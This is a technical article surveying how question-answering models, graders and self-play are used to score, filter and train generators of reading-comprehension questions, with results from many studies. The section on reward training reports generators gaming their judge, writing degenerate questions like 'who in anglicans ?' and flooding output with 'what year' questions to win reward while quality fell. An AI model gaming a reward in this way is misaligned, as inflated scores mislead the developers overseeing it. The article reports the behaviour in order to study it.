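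For each question, a small model finds the units closest in meaning, and a reranker gives each of these a relevance score. If a complete list scores poorly, the program also tries shorter runs of its items. The score for the whole set of questions is then

answerability = questions whose best unit scores above 2.5 / all questions

K and colleagues tried six thresholds from 0 to 7.5 and judged 2.5 to be the best compromise. A higher threshold lowered answerability and coverage (the share of necessary units that the questions address), but it also lowered the measured repetition among the questions. They did not check this threshold against human verdicts on individual questions, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a reader could answer 90% of the questions.

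In the human test mentioned earlier, five to seven people chose the better of two sets of questions for each of 24 passages, considering answerability, coverage, repetition and the variety of question types. The answerability score matched their choice for 17 passages, the coverage score for 19, and a majority vote among the four automatic measures for 18. Random guessing would match 17 or more choices about 3% of the time, so the agreement is probably real. But the raters were judging overall quality and could prefer a set for reasons other than answerability.

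The scores also vary with the type of text. Answerability was 87% to 96% for questions about car manuals but only 41% to 63% for questions about fiction. K and colleagues attribute the low scores to dialogue and to facts that stories imply without stating. If so, some sound questions failed because no single unit matched them well, just as a weak judge fails sound questions that are too hard for it. K and colleagues limit the method to factual questions that don't require inference.

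Relevance is a weaker test than answering. It gives no answer to compare with the reference answer. The method also scores each unit separately, so in the FitBand example, the sentence about the product launch would probably score well whether the company was based in Mumbai or Delhi. And an ambiguous question may match many units, but the program keeps only the best score.

Taking the best score also gives a broken question more chances to score well in a longer document, such as one with 12 windows. K and colleagues' results don't show a consistent rise with length, but the questions also differed, which could have hidden the effect. The method is best suited to finding questions unrelated to the document, which it can do with little compute and the same result every time.

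### A larger window does not settle the matter

Many current models can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens, so truncation is often avoidable, but a model may still read a long text poorly. MiniMax-Text-01 has an advertised window of four million tokens, but it scored only 45 out of 100 in tests by Chen and colleagues, below most models with windows of 128,000.

Most of the leading models compared did worse as the texts got longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, scoring 74.5 on texts of about 8,000 tokens and 71.8 on texts of about 256,000. All the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 7 to 11 points lower on tasks that required information from across the document than on tasks that depended on one part of it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this difference was larger than the drop between 8,000 and 256,000 tokens.

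Banerjee and colleagues varied the length of the text from 10,000 to one million characters while keeping the questions the same. They hid a sentence such as "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years" at one of four depths in unrelated passages from books. One-step questions were of the form "which character could not eat fish-based meals?" Two-step questions were of the form "who could not eat brandade?", and answering them also requires knowing that brandade is made from cod. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models gave only an answer.

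| Model | One step, 10,000 characters | One step, 1 million | Two steps, 10,000 | Two steps, 100,000 | Two steps, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 100 | 69 | 81 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 56 | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 50 | 63 | 50 | 25 |

Each figure is based on only 16 cases, so a single answer changes it by about 6 points, and the rise for Gemini 3 Flash may be chance. The fall for Gemini 2.5 Flash is too large to be chance. It got at least 14 of 16 one-step questions right at every length, but on two-step questions it was already unreliable at 100,000 characters, a small fraction of its context window. Newer models are available, but these results show why a developer should test a judge on questions like the generated ones rather than rely on a simple search for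 a hidden sentence.

Longer texts lowered accuracy much less when the wording of the question matched the text. In another test, the researchers hid two plainly stated facts, like those about FitBand, among thousands of unrelated one-sentence facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at every length. This effect of wording could distort a comparison of question generators. Copied phrases make answers easier to find in a long text, so more sound questions will fail when a generator paraphrases well than when it copies from the document.

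The position of the relevant information also affects accuracy. *K2-Horizon* cites earlier work in which accuracy fell when that information was in the middle of a long input. Banerjee and colleagues gave four models the same retrieved lines twice, once in the order the ordinary search had ranked them and once with a reranker's choices first. Accuracy was higher with the reranker's choices first in 15 of 20 comparisons and lower in two. Each comparison used only eight questions, so the individual results are uncertain, but the overall direction is clear.

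Asking the judge to cite the lines it used can show whether it found the evidence. GPT-5 answered 86% of the news questions correctly when it had all the relevant articles, but it also cited every line marked as necessary for only 28%. Some of the missing lines may not have been needed, so an incomplete citation is a reason to check a pass rather than reject it. Asking for citations can also change the judge's accuracy. On these questions, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 68% to 82% but lowered that of the smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning from 76% to 48%.

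### Testing the passage and the whole text separately

A generated question usually comes from a small part of the document, so a judge can check most of its quality without reading a long text. The developers of K2-Horizon used this idea to create training data for reading long documents. They divided documents into sections of at most 512 tokens, kept the documents that scored well for quality, and sampled four good sections from each. A large model saw only these sections and used them to write and answer one question. The developers then paired the question and answer with the full document, which could be up to 512,000 tokens long.

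The model that wrote the answer read only about 2,000 tokens, so it should have made far fewer mistakes than if it had searched the whole document. This method produced 6.48 million training examples.

It depends on what *K2-Horizon* calls answer invariance, meaning that the answer must stay the same when the rest of the document is added. The prompt therefore rules out questions that ask for a count or a list of "all" items, and questions about the document's structure. For example, a passage may mention three factories while the whole report mentions seven.

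Ruling out these types doesn't guarantee invariance. For example, a passage might give a project's budget as $2 million and a later chapter might revise it to $3 million. Banerjee and colleagues had a similar problem with questions about scientific papers. They had to add an author's name or a few words from the title to each question, because "What evaluation metrics were used?" is clear to someone reading one paper but too vague when there are 11.

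The earlier test that gives the judge only the source passage is therefore worth running on every question, not just on those that failed. It shows whether the question is sound on its passage, while the full text shows whether the question still has only one good answer:

| Source passage | Full text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Intended answer | Intended answer | The question is sound, and the judge found the evidence |
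| Intended answer | Another answer or none | The question is ambiguous in the full text, or the judge missed the passage |
| Another answer or none | Intended answer | The question needs information from elsewhere in the document, or the judge guessed |
| Another answer or none | Another answer or none | The question or reference answer is wrong, or the question is too hard for the judge |

A result in the second row can come from a fault in the question or a fault in the judge. To tell which, a developer can have the judge answer the question from each of the other windows and collect any answers that differ from the reference answer. If the text supports one of these rival answers, the question is ambiguous. This check uses the same 12 windows as before.

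Searching the other windows for rival answers requires a follow-up check, because false alarms add up across windows just as false passes do. If the judge invents a rival answer in 5% of windows, about 43% of sound questions will get at least one false alarm from 11 other windows. A second model or a person can compare each rival answer with its window, which takes much less time than reading the document. The search also misses rival answers that depend on several windows, such as a revised budget that the reader has to add up from different chapters.

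When a question combines several passages, the judge needs all of them in the passage test. *K2-Horizon* adds another check for questions written about sets of 3 to 24 documents. A model tries to answer each question from each required document alone, and the program rejects the question if any single document is enough. A model from a different family than the one that wrote the answer then looks for wrong answers and ambiguity. In runs with a tight deadline, the developers only checked whether the answering model agreed with the model that had written the question. In the three main runs, about a quarter of the examples passed all the checks (47,653 passed and about 145,000 failed).

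## Using the score to filter questions or train a generator

Many developers use the score to improve a set of questions rather than to measure a generator. They can discard questions that fail, choose the best of several candidates, or train the generator to write questions that pass. The judge's errors matter more with each of these uses. A filter only sorts questions the generator would have written anyway, but training changes the generator until it writes whatever the judge rewards, which can include broken questions.

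### Discarding the questions that fail

Developers call the standard filter round-trip consistency. Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, used it to make training data from Wikipedia text in four steps:

1. One model picks a likely answer from a passage. In their example, the passage says that Boston took part in the first modern World Series in 1903, and the model picks "1903".
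2. A second model writes a question for this answer, "when did the red sox first go to the world series".
3. A third model answers the question from the passage, without seeing the original answer.
4. The program keeps the question if the two answers match, as they do here.

The researchers ran this on 8 million stretches of text with two sets of models, one trained on SQuAD 2.0 and one on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. The filter kept 2.4 million questions from the first set and 3.2 million from the second.

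They also read 90 of the results. Of the 46 questions that had passed, 39% were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 that had failed. These figures allow a rough estimate of how many correct questions the filter discarded. If it keeps 30 questions out of 100, about 12 of those are correct (30 × 0.39), but so are about 11 of the 70 it discards (70 × 0.16). The share of correct questions rises from 23% to 39%, but nearly half of the correct questions are discarded. If the filter keeps 40 out of 100, it discards about 38% of the correct questions.

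Models trained on the filtered questions did better than models trained on unfiltered ones, even though most of the filtered questions were probably faulty. Adding the filtered questions from both sources raised a BERT model's exact match on SQuAD 2.0 from 78.7% to 81.2%.

The filter discards sound questions, and it discards hard ones more often than easy ones. Random losses would matter little, because generating more questions is easy. *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems* (2020) points out that a question can be too difficult for the filtering model and still be of high quality, and *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) makes the same objection.

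Generator B from the earlier example shows the size of the effect. Out of 100 questions, it writes 45 easy sound ones, 45 hard sound ones and 10 broken ones. The judge passes 95%, 50% and 10% of these, so about 66 questions survive. Broken questions fall from 10% of the set to under 2%, but hard ones also fall, from 45% to 34%. A model that trains on the survivors gets less practice on the questions it could learn most from. If the survivors become a test, the judge can't fairly be one of the models under test. It will score close to 100% because it has already answered every question as intended.

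*Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) recommends filtering with a different model from the one being trained, preferably a stronger one. If a model filters its own training questions, it trains only on questions it can already answer.

A second model also helps when the generator is the strongest model available. *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023) had GPT-4 write questions with answers, then answer the questions again without seeing its first answers, and kept only the questions whose two answers matched. This removes occasional mistakes, but if GPT-4 makes the same mistake about a passage both times, the wrong answer is kept.

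*End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation* samples several questions with answers for each passage and ranks them by the probability the generator assigns them, without a separate question-answering model to judge them. This takes less compute and doesn't penalise questions for being hard to answer. However, a generator can also assign a high probability to a broken question.

### Choosing the best of several candidates

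Another use of the score is to generate several questions for the same answer and keep the one that scores highest. Mohammadshahi and colleagues tested this with RQUGE. They sampled many candidates for each passage and answer, sorted them by the probability the generator assigned them, and selected the one with the highest RQUGE score from the first K. With K = 1, this is simply the generator's most probable question. Raters then scored the chosen questions for 250 passages on grammar, answerability and relevance.

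Choosing from 5 candidates raised the total human score by 7.49% compared with using the generator's top-ranked question. With 50 candidates, the average score was 1.1% lower than with 5, but the difference was not significant. The test left out cases where all the methods chose the same question, so the average gain over all passages would be smaller.

The gain can stop so early because adding candidates doesn't make the judge any less likely to pass a broken question. Suppose that 60% of the candidates are sound, and that the judge passes 95% of sound questions and 10% of broken ones. Each candidate then has a 61% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of 5 passes is 99%. Choosing at random among those that pass gives a sound question about 93% of the time, up from 60% without the judge. With 50 candidates, the figure is still about 93%.

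More candidates can even do harm when a passage is so difficult that the generator writes only broken questions about it. The chance that at least one candidate passes is 41% with 5 candidates and over 99% with 50. A developer who discards a passage when all its candidates fail would therefore drop many such passages with 5 candidates and almost none with 50.

Mohammadshahi and colleagues also used the selected questions as training data. They took texts from MS MARCO, the collection that RQUGE's judge had not trained on, and used a program to pick out names and similar phrases as answers. A generator wrote several questions for each answer, and they used RQUGE to choose one. They then trained a small question-answering model, T5-small, first on SQuAD and then on the chosen questions.

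On average, the model's F1 was 18.3% higher and its exact match 22.2% higher than with the best alternative way of choosing questions. These are relative gains, so a rise in F1 from 0.40 to 0.47 is a gain of about 18%. The alternatives included two other automatic metrics and picking the question the generator ranked highest. The answers were all under four tokens, which makes them easy for RQUGE to compare, so the gain may not extend to questions with long answers.

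### Training the generator on the score

Selection can only find good questions that the generator already writes. To make the generator write more of them, developers can use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes questions with above-average rewards more likely.

Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, tested whether this improves the questions. They first trained a generator to reproduce human-written questions from SQuAD, using the design of the 2017 system by Yuan and colleagues. That system had also used question answering as a reward, but without a human evaluation of the results. Hosking and Riedel then continued training with up to three rewards:

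- the token F1 of a question-answering model's answer to the generated question
- the question's perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds its wording, with lower perplexity earning a higher reward
- the verdict of a discriminator, a model trained to tell generated questions from human-written ones

Three people rated 300 questions from 1 to 5 for fluency and for relevance to the passage and the answer. The table compares these ratings with the changes in the automatic scores.

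| Questions | Change in F1 | Change in perplexity | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before reward training | – | – | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| After training on F1 and perplexity | +2.0 | −16.3 | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| After training on all three rewards | +1.3 | −6.2 | 2.89 | 2.82 |
| Human-written | – | – | 4.67 | 4.72 |

Both automatic scores improved, but people found the questions less fluent and less relevant. The discriminator did not solve the problem, even when it kept training alongside the generator.

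One passage traces the beliefs of the United Methodist Church to the writings of its founders, "especially john wesley and charles wesley (anglicans)". The reference answer is the two names, and the human-written question asks for two of the church's founders. After training on F1 alone, the generator wrote "who in anglicans ?" This is hardly a question, but the generator had learned to point the judge to the answer. The word "who" indicates that the answer is a person, and "anglicans" is right next to the two names in the passage.

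Across the test set, training on F1 alone raised F1 by 3.9 points and perplexity by 226. A perplexity reward should prevent unnatural wording, but when used alone it led the generator to repeat "according to the writings of the church 's founders". With both rewards, the generator wrote "who are the writings of the church 's founders?", which looks more like a question but makes no sense. The raters saw only questions from generators trained with combined rewards, so the fall in ratings can't be attributed to the F1 reward alone.

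The question-answering score correlated with human ratings of relevance at 0.439, and perplexity correlated with ratings of fluency at 0.355. Hosking and Riedel found that the automatic scores could identify the worst questions but did not separate middling questions from good ones. They therefore suggest using the scores to filter or rank questions instead of training on them, and the later RQUGE experiment supports this. A filter only has to remove the worst questions, which the scores can identify, but training pushes questions toward the high end of the scale, where the scores are not informative.

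The formula for the pass rate shows how a score can rise while the questions get worse. Take the generator from the calculation above, with 60% sound questions and a pass rate of 61%. Suppose that training lowers the share of sound questions to 50% but teaches the generator to write broken questions that the judge passes half the time instead of 10%. The pass rate becomes

0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.50 ≈ 0.73

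The score has risen by 12 points although the generator has become 10 points worse. A developer who measured the judge's false-pass rate, f, only before training would miss this, because f has changed since then.

In *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020) found that a different reward can work. They trained a generator on HotpotQA and compared three rewards, separately and together. The fluency reward was again based on perplexity. The relevance reward came from a classifier trained to distinguish human-written questions from damaged ones. Some damaged questions belonged to another document, and others had a name swapped for one from the same document or from elsewhere.

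The answerability reward was based on the confidence of SpanBERT, an extractive question-answering model. SpanBERT gives each possible answer span a start probability and an end probability, and the reward depends on the highest geometric mean of the two across all spans. If the best span has a start probability of 0.9 and an end probability of 0.4, the confidence is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The reward doesn't compare the span with a reference answer, so the generator can earn a high reward for a question that SpanBERT answers confidently but incorrectly.

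Xie and colleagues then had people rate questions about 200 documents for fluency (1 to 5), relevance (1 to 3), and answerability (0 to 1).

| Reward | Fluency | Relevance | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 2.77 | 0.67 |
| Fluency | 4.07 | 2.78 | 0.61 |
| Relevance | 4.24 | 2.83 | 0.70 |
| Answerability | 3.82 | 2.63 | 0.46 |
| All three | 4.10 | 2.72 | 0.53 |

Training on relevance improved all three ratings. Training on answerability lowered all three, and the largest drop was in answerability itself.

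Training on the answerability reward led the generator to exploit a bias in the judge, SpanBERT. The share of generated questions that asked "what year" rose from 11.2% to 45.0%. Many HotpotQA questions ask about dates, and Xie and colleagues think SpanBERT had learned to assign high confidence to any question that asked for a year. When they trained on all three rewards, one question that received a high reward was "The Worst Journey in The Worst Journey was born in what year?" A sensible question about who publishes a magazine that John Stoltenberg used to edit received a low reward because answering it required combining two facts.

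SpanBERT answered human-written HotpotQA questions fairly well, with an F1 of 83.4, but that score is weak evidence of how it treats the strange questions that a generator produces in training. The relevance classifier had been trained to reject damaged questions, which is probably one reason it was the better reward. Its scores also followed human ratings most closely, while the median answerability reward was low for both answerable and unanswerable questions. Xie and colleagues therefore advise checking a reward against human ratings before training on it. An improvement in BLEU would have been misleading, since the generator's BLEU score rose with every reward.

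### Self-play without a reference answer

The judges in those two studies were weak by current standards, and Xie and colleagues expected answerability rewards to work better as question answering improved. Since 2025, researchers have used a similar reward to train much more capable models through self-play, in which one model writes problems, another tries to solve them, and both learn from the results.

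In *R-Zero* (2025), by Huang, Yu and colleagues, both models start as copies of the same language model. The Challenger, which is the generator, writes mathematics problems. The Solver, which acts as the judge, answers each problem ten times. The most common answer becomes the answer key, and p is the share of the ten answers that agree with it. The Challenger's reward is

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

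If all ten answers agree, the problem is too easy and the reward is 0. If eight agree, the reward is 0.4, and if five agree, it reaches its maximum of 1. With fewer than five it falls again, to 0.6 for three. The formula is based on the idea that a learner gains most from problems it solves about half the time, because its results then vary most. If p is the probability of a right answer, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2.

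The program also penalizes repetition. It groups problems with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every problem in that group. In a batch of 128, each of 32 similar problems would lose 0.25.

Once trained, the Challenger writes 8,000 problems, and the program keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The Solver then trains to give the majority answer, and the cycle repeats.

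This reward measures how much the Solver's answers to the same question differ, whereas the earlier rewards tried to measure whether the question was sound. The Challenger is instructed to supply an answer with each problem, but *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) points out that the reward uses the Solver's vote instead. A sound problem that the Solver gets right half the time earns the full reward, but so does an ambiguous problem with two defensible answers that each get five votes.

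Huang and colleagues argue that the filter removes many faulty problems, because very low agreement often means a problem is ambiguous or its answer unreliable. Turning the filter off lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7. But the ambiguous problem with a five-to-five split would pass the filter.

To see what happened as the problems got harder, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 200 problems from each of the first three rounds and treated its answers as correct. They used a Gemini model in a separate check. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The second column gives the accuracy of the fixed step-15 version of the Solver, so a drop means the problems became harder.

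| Training step | Fixed Solver's accuracy | Majority answers correct, by GPT-4o | Majority answers correct, by Gemini | Average mathematics score after this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 59% | 79% | 71% | 48.1 |
| 30 | 53% | 69% | 56% | 48.4 |
| 45 | 47% | 63% | 49% | 49.1 |
| 60 | – | – | 42% | 46.5 |

The Solver's majority answer became much less reliable as the problems got harder, according to both GPT-4o and Gemini. Their estimates differ by 14 points at step 45, so its exact reliability is uncertain.

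The Solver kept improving for three rounds anyway. Its average mathematics score rose from 42.6 before training to 49.1 at step 45, although about half of the answers it was learning were wrong by Gemini's count. The score then fell at step 60.

Wrong answers can't fully explain this fall. A smaller, 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked at step 15, when about 71% of its answers were still correct, while the larger model was still improving with only 49% correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model that trains only on its own output also loses variety and amplifies its biases. Variety mattered, since removing the penalty for repetition lowered the larger model's average mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8.

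The results were worse when a single model played both roles. Only 63% of its majority answers were correct at step 15 and 33% at step 45, and its mathematics score peaked in the first round. The researchers suggest that a model becomes overconfident about problems it has written. The same effect is a risk when developers let one model both write and judge questions about a text.

Later systems try to choose better problems. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the Challenger some human-written examples and adds human-written problems to the Solver's training. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses several versions of the Solver and adds a reward for problems on which they disagree. The answer key still comes from a majority vote over all their answers, so it will be wrong whenever most of those answers contain the same mistake.

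A more reliable solution is to get the answer from a source other than a model. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model proposes and solves programming tasks, and the system runs the code to check the results. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the 4-billion-parameter model nevertheless scored lower on mathematics with this method than with R-Zero (46.4 against 49.9). R-Zero trains directly on mathematics problems, which may have outweighed its less reliable answers.

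Harder problems contain more errors, even when a program calculates the answers. *VeRA* (2026) created new versions of competition mathematics problems, using a program to supply the answers for each family of variants. Experts checked 220 versions of ordinary difficulty and found no errors. Of 2,299 versions meant to be harder than the originals, 1,733 (75%) passed the first check, and another 454 passed after repairs.

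### Keeping the questions that models fail

People who build difficult tests often reverse the usual filter and keep only questions that current models get wrong. This selects for hard questions, but also for questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of those correctly is marked wrong. The risk grows as models improve. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, about 35% of the weaker judge's failures were broken questions, compared with 84% of the stronger judge's, and a test built from either judge's failures would contain the same share of broken questions.

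The best-known case is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a collection of expert-level questions intended to stay difficult for leading models. The organisers rejected questions that leading models answered correctly, and human reviewers then looked at the rest. The filter works the same way on generated questions, but human experts wrote these, so their faults are not evidence about generators.

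In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, compared the exam's chemistry and biology answers with published research. Using both human and AI review, it found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully. FutureHouse did not audit the questions that the organisers had rejected, so its results can't show how many of the errors were due to the filter and how many to hasty review.

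The organisers later did their own check and estimated the error rate at 18%. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted, and Scale AI, one of the exam's organisers, offered rewards for reports of serious errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026) was a later and larger correction, in which experts repaired and rechecked 1,143 flawed questions without changing what each was meant to test. The experts used models' answers as supporting evidence but made the final decisions themselves. They kept a separate group for questions they could not resolve.

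Some newer tests include this check in their design. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), contributors wrote mathematics questions that at most three of five models could answer. The contributors also had to write out a solution, which in several cases revealed a mistake in their answer. Many revised their questions after reading the models' replies, even when the questions had already met the requirement. If no model solved a question in the final evaluation, its author had to review it again.

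The same approach works for existing tests. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers gave several models 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams and reread every question that at most one model answered correctly. Two of these, both from the same high-school exam, had a wrong answer key. The others were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models had not seen.

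## How the score compares with human raters and stronger models

The calculations so far assume that we know which questions are sound. In practice, people determine this by reading and rating the questions. The main automatic alternative to scoring with a question-answering model is direct grading, in which a language model reads the text and the question and rates the question's quality. Researchers have compared both methods with human ratings of the same questions.

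### How far human raters agree

Fu and colleagues built *QGEval*, the benchmark with the Töregene Khatun example, from 100 SQuAD passages and 100 HotpotQA passages, each with a reference answer. They collected 15 questions for each passage, one written by a person and 14 by different generators, from small trained models to GPT-4. Three postgraduate students who specialise in question generation and answering rated the questions without knowing which generator had written each one. The table shows how well the raters agreed on seven qualities, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

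| Quality | What the raters checked | Alpha, first round | Alpha, after review | Average rating (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Is it grammatical and well formed? | 0.226 | 0.427 | 2.97 |
| Clarity | Is it specific and unambiguous? | 0.375 | 0.576 | 2.91 |
| Conciseness | Is it free of needless words? | 0.515 | 0.755 | 2.92 |
| Relevance | Does it ask about key information? | 0.233 | 0.437 | 2.99 |
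| Consistency | Does it fit the facts in the passage? | 0.181 | 0.445 | 2.93 |
| Answerability | Does the passage give a definite answer? | 0.354 | 0.661 | 2.79 |
| Answer consistency | Is the reference answer correct for it? | 0.559 | 0.800 | 2.59 |

Between the rounds, the raters reviewed identical questions that had received different scores and ratings where one person was two points away from the other two. They discussed any question that had received a 1, a 2 and a 3. Agreement rose for every quality, but the three raters' later scores were no longer independent. Two education experts then checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found over 96% of the ratings correct for each quality.

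A single quick human rating is therefore a poor standard, and a metric that disagrees with one may well be right. The average of three raters is much better. If alpha is used as a rough estimate of one rater's reliability, the average has a reliability of 3α / (1 + 2α), and even a perfect metric would correlate with the average only at about the square root of that value. For answerability, the first-round alpha of 0.354 gives a reliability of 0.62 and a maximum correlation of about 0.79. For answer consistency, the maximum is about 0.89. These limits should be higher for the reviewed ratings, so noise in the human ratings can't explain why most automatic methods correlate with them at 0.5 or less.

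A shortage of bad questions explains more. Most of the ratings were 3, and correlations shrink when nearly all questions are good. Suppose a metric passes 90% of sound questions and 10% of broken ones. Its results correlate with whether the questions are sound at 0.80 if half the questions are broken, 0.50 if 5% are, and 0.26 if 1% are, although the two pass rates stay the same. A metric's correlation for relevance, where almost every question got full marks, therefore can't be fairly compared with its correlation for answer consistency.

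Answer consistency was also the only quality on which the top five sources differed significantly from the bottom five. GPT-3.5, given no examples, wrote questions that were about as answerable as human-written ones (2.82 against 2.83) but scored much lower on answer consistency (2.16 against 2.77).

### Answering compared with direct grading

In *ErrEval*, Fu and colleagues used the same ratings to compare RQUGE with models that grade questions directly. Each grader received the passage, the reference answer, the question and the criteria for one quality. It reasoned step by step before giving a score. The table shows some of the Pearson correlations with the human ratings.

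| Method | Fluency | Answerability | Answer consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| RQUGE | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

RQUGE's scores match human ratings of answer consistency more closely than any of the graders' scores do. They are almost unrelated to fluency, because a question-answering model can often answer a clumsily worded question.

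The low figure for answerability is more surprising. In one *QGEval* passage, Dinwiddie sends 40 men to build a fort, and Governor Duquesne sends a French force of 500 to relieve Saint-Pierre. The reference answer is 40, but the generated question was "How many men did Duquesne send to relieve Saint-Pierre?" The raters gave this question full marks for answerability and the lowest mark for answer consistency. A good question-answering model will answer 500, which doesn't match 40, so RQUGE should give the question a low score, which agrees with the raters' mark for answer consistency but not with their mark for answerability.

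This also helps to explain why Mohammadshahi and colleagues found a much higher correlation of 0.69 on SQuAD questions, since their answerability ratings partly covered what *QGEval* calls answer consistency. A judge that can decline to answer helps to separate answerability from answer consistency, because a refusal and a mismatched answer indicate different faults.

The graders' advantage on answerability was larger on a second collection, SimQG, which contains 500 questions from three generators. RQUGE's correlation there was 0.35, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.67 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

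These results compare particular systems, so they don't settle which method is better. RQUGE uses an older and much smaller model than GPT-4o, and the study had GPT-4o grade the questions but not answer them. But half of the *QGEval* passages come from SQuAD, whose questions were part of the RQUGE judge's training, so RQUGE's 0.56 may be higher than it would be on unfamiliar texts.

### Telling the grader what is wrong

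Direct graders tend to be too generous. Fu and colleagues found that LLaMA-3 gave the top score of 3 to 84% of the questions that people had rated 2 or lower for answerability, and to 94% of those rated 2 or lower for answer consistency. If a score of 3 counts as a pass, these figures are the grader's f, and a developer who relied on it would let through almost every mismatched question. The researchers measured this only for LLaMA-3, the weakest of the four graders on average.

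*ErrEval* tries to correct this by having a small model look for faults before the grader scores the question. The method works as follows:

1. An error detector based on RoBERTa reads the passage, the reference answer and the question. It chooses from ten kinds of error, such as "vague", "information not mentioned" and "off target answer", or reports that there is no error.
2. A program selects the errors that matter for the quality under review. A spelling mistake, for example, counts towards fluency but not answerability.
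3. The program adds these errors and their definitions to the grader's prompt, with a warning that they may be inaccurate.
4. The grader gives its score and a reason.

To train the detector, the researchers had GPT-4o write questions with particular errors and kept those where at least two of three language models were confident the error was present. They then added questions from older generators, accepting the detector's reliable predictions automatically and checking a sample of the doubtful ones by hand. The final detector found exactly the right set of errors for 76% of 140 hand-labelled questions, compared with 39% for GPT-4o. The researchers also used these 140 questions to choose the best version of the detector, so 76% is probably a little high.

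| Grader | Answerability, alone → with detector | Answer consistency, alone → with detector |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.21 → 0.34 | 0.12 → 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.37 → 0.41 | 0.38 → 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 → 0.34 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.43 → 0.53 |

All four graders improved, though GPT-4o improved the least. None of them reached RQUGE's 0.56 on answer consistency. LLaMA-3 still gave top marks to 81% of the questions with poor answer consistency, down from 94%.

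The detector helped LLaMA-3 score the question "How many percent of Americans are not rich?" The passage compares the wealth of the 400 richest Americans with that of everyone else but doesn't say how many people are rich. LLaMA-3 first rated the question definitely answerable, reasoning that everyone outside the top 400 was not rich. After the detector reported that the question asked for information not in the passage, LLaMA-3 gave it the lowest score, as the human raters had. The detector can also mislead a grader. In another case, it reported a factual error in a sound question, and LLaMA-3 lowered the consistency score. Such harm was rare, as about 98% of the scores that LLaMA-3 had right at first stayed the same.

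Better error detection would bring LLaMA-3's scores only a little closer to the human ratings. On 300 questions with hand-labelled errors, its average correlation with those ratings was 0.29 without error information, 0.46 with the detector and 0.50 with the human labels. Even with the human labels, its scores often differed from those of the human raters.

The detector also accepts at most 512 tokens, so it has the same problem with long texts as the older question-answering models used as judges.

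### Ranking question sets and rating answers

In the ELOQUENT contest, language models graded whole sets of questions as well as single answers. Šindelář and Bojar had GPT-4.1-mini compare sets of questions about the same text in groups of three. It picked the best and worst sets on four criteria, including how well the questions covered the text and how useful they were for learning it. The best set got 3 points, the worst got 1 and the other got 2. The researchers repeated this with two other graders, then revised a small sample of GPT-4.1-mini's rankings by hand.

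| Questions written by | Graded by GPT-4.1-mini | Graded by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Graded by GPT-4.1-nano | Sample revised by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 2.69 | 2.55 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| The texts' own creators | 2.15 | 2.17 | 1.95 | 1.85 |
| DeepSeek and LLaMA | 1.77 | 1.93 | 1.78 | 2.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.83 | 1.45 |

GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini gave the same ranking, which eases the worry that GPT-4.1-mini was favouring a closely related model. Rearranging the criteria in the prompt made little difference. GPT-4.1-nano was a worse grader because it raised Mistral's questions to third place, although many of them were about a completely different part of the text.

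However, graders can agree and still be wrong. The manual revision changed about half of the individual rankings in the sample, mostly by one point, and moved the creators' questions from second place to third. The sample had only one document for each type of material, so this is weak evidence about the true order, but it shows that people still need to read the questions even when two models agree.

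The ratings of answers were less reliable. Three models scored answers from 0 to 100 without seeing a reference answer. The organisers then scrambled the words of some answers and paired others with unrelated texts, which should have brought the scores close to 0. GPT-4.1-nano's average fell from 66 to 13 and Gemma 3's from 83 to 33, but Mistral 7B's fell only from 62 to 55.

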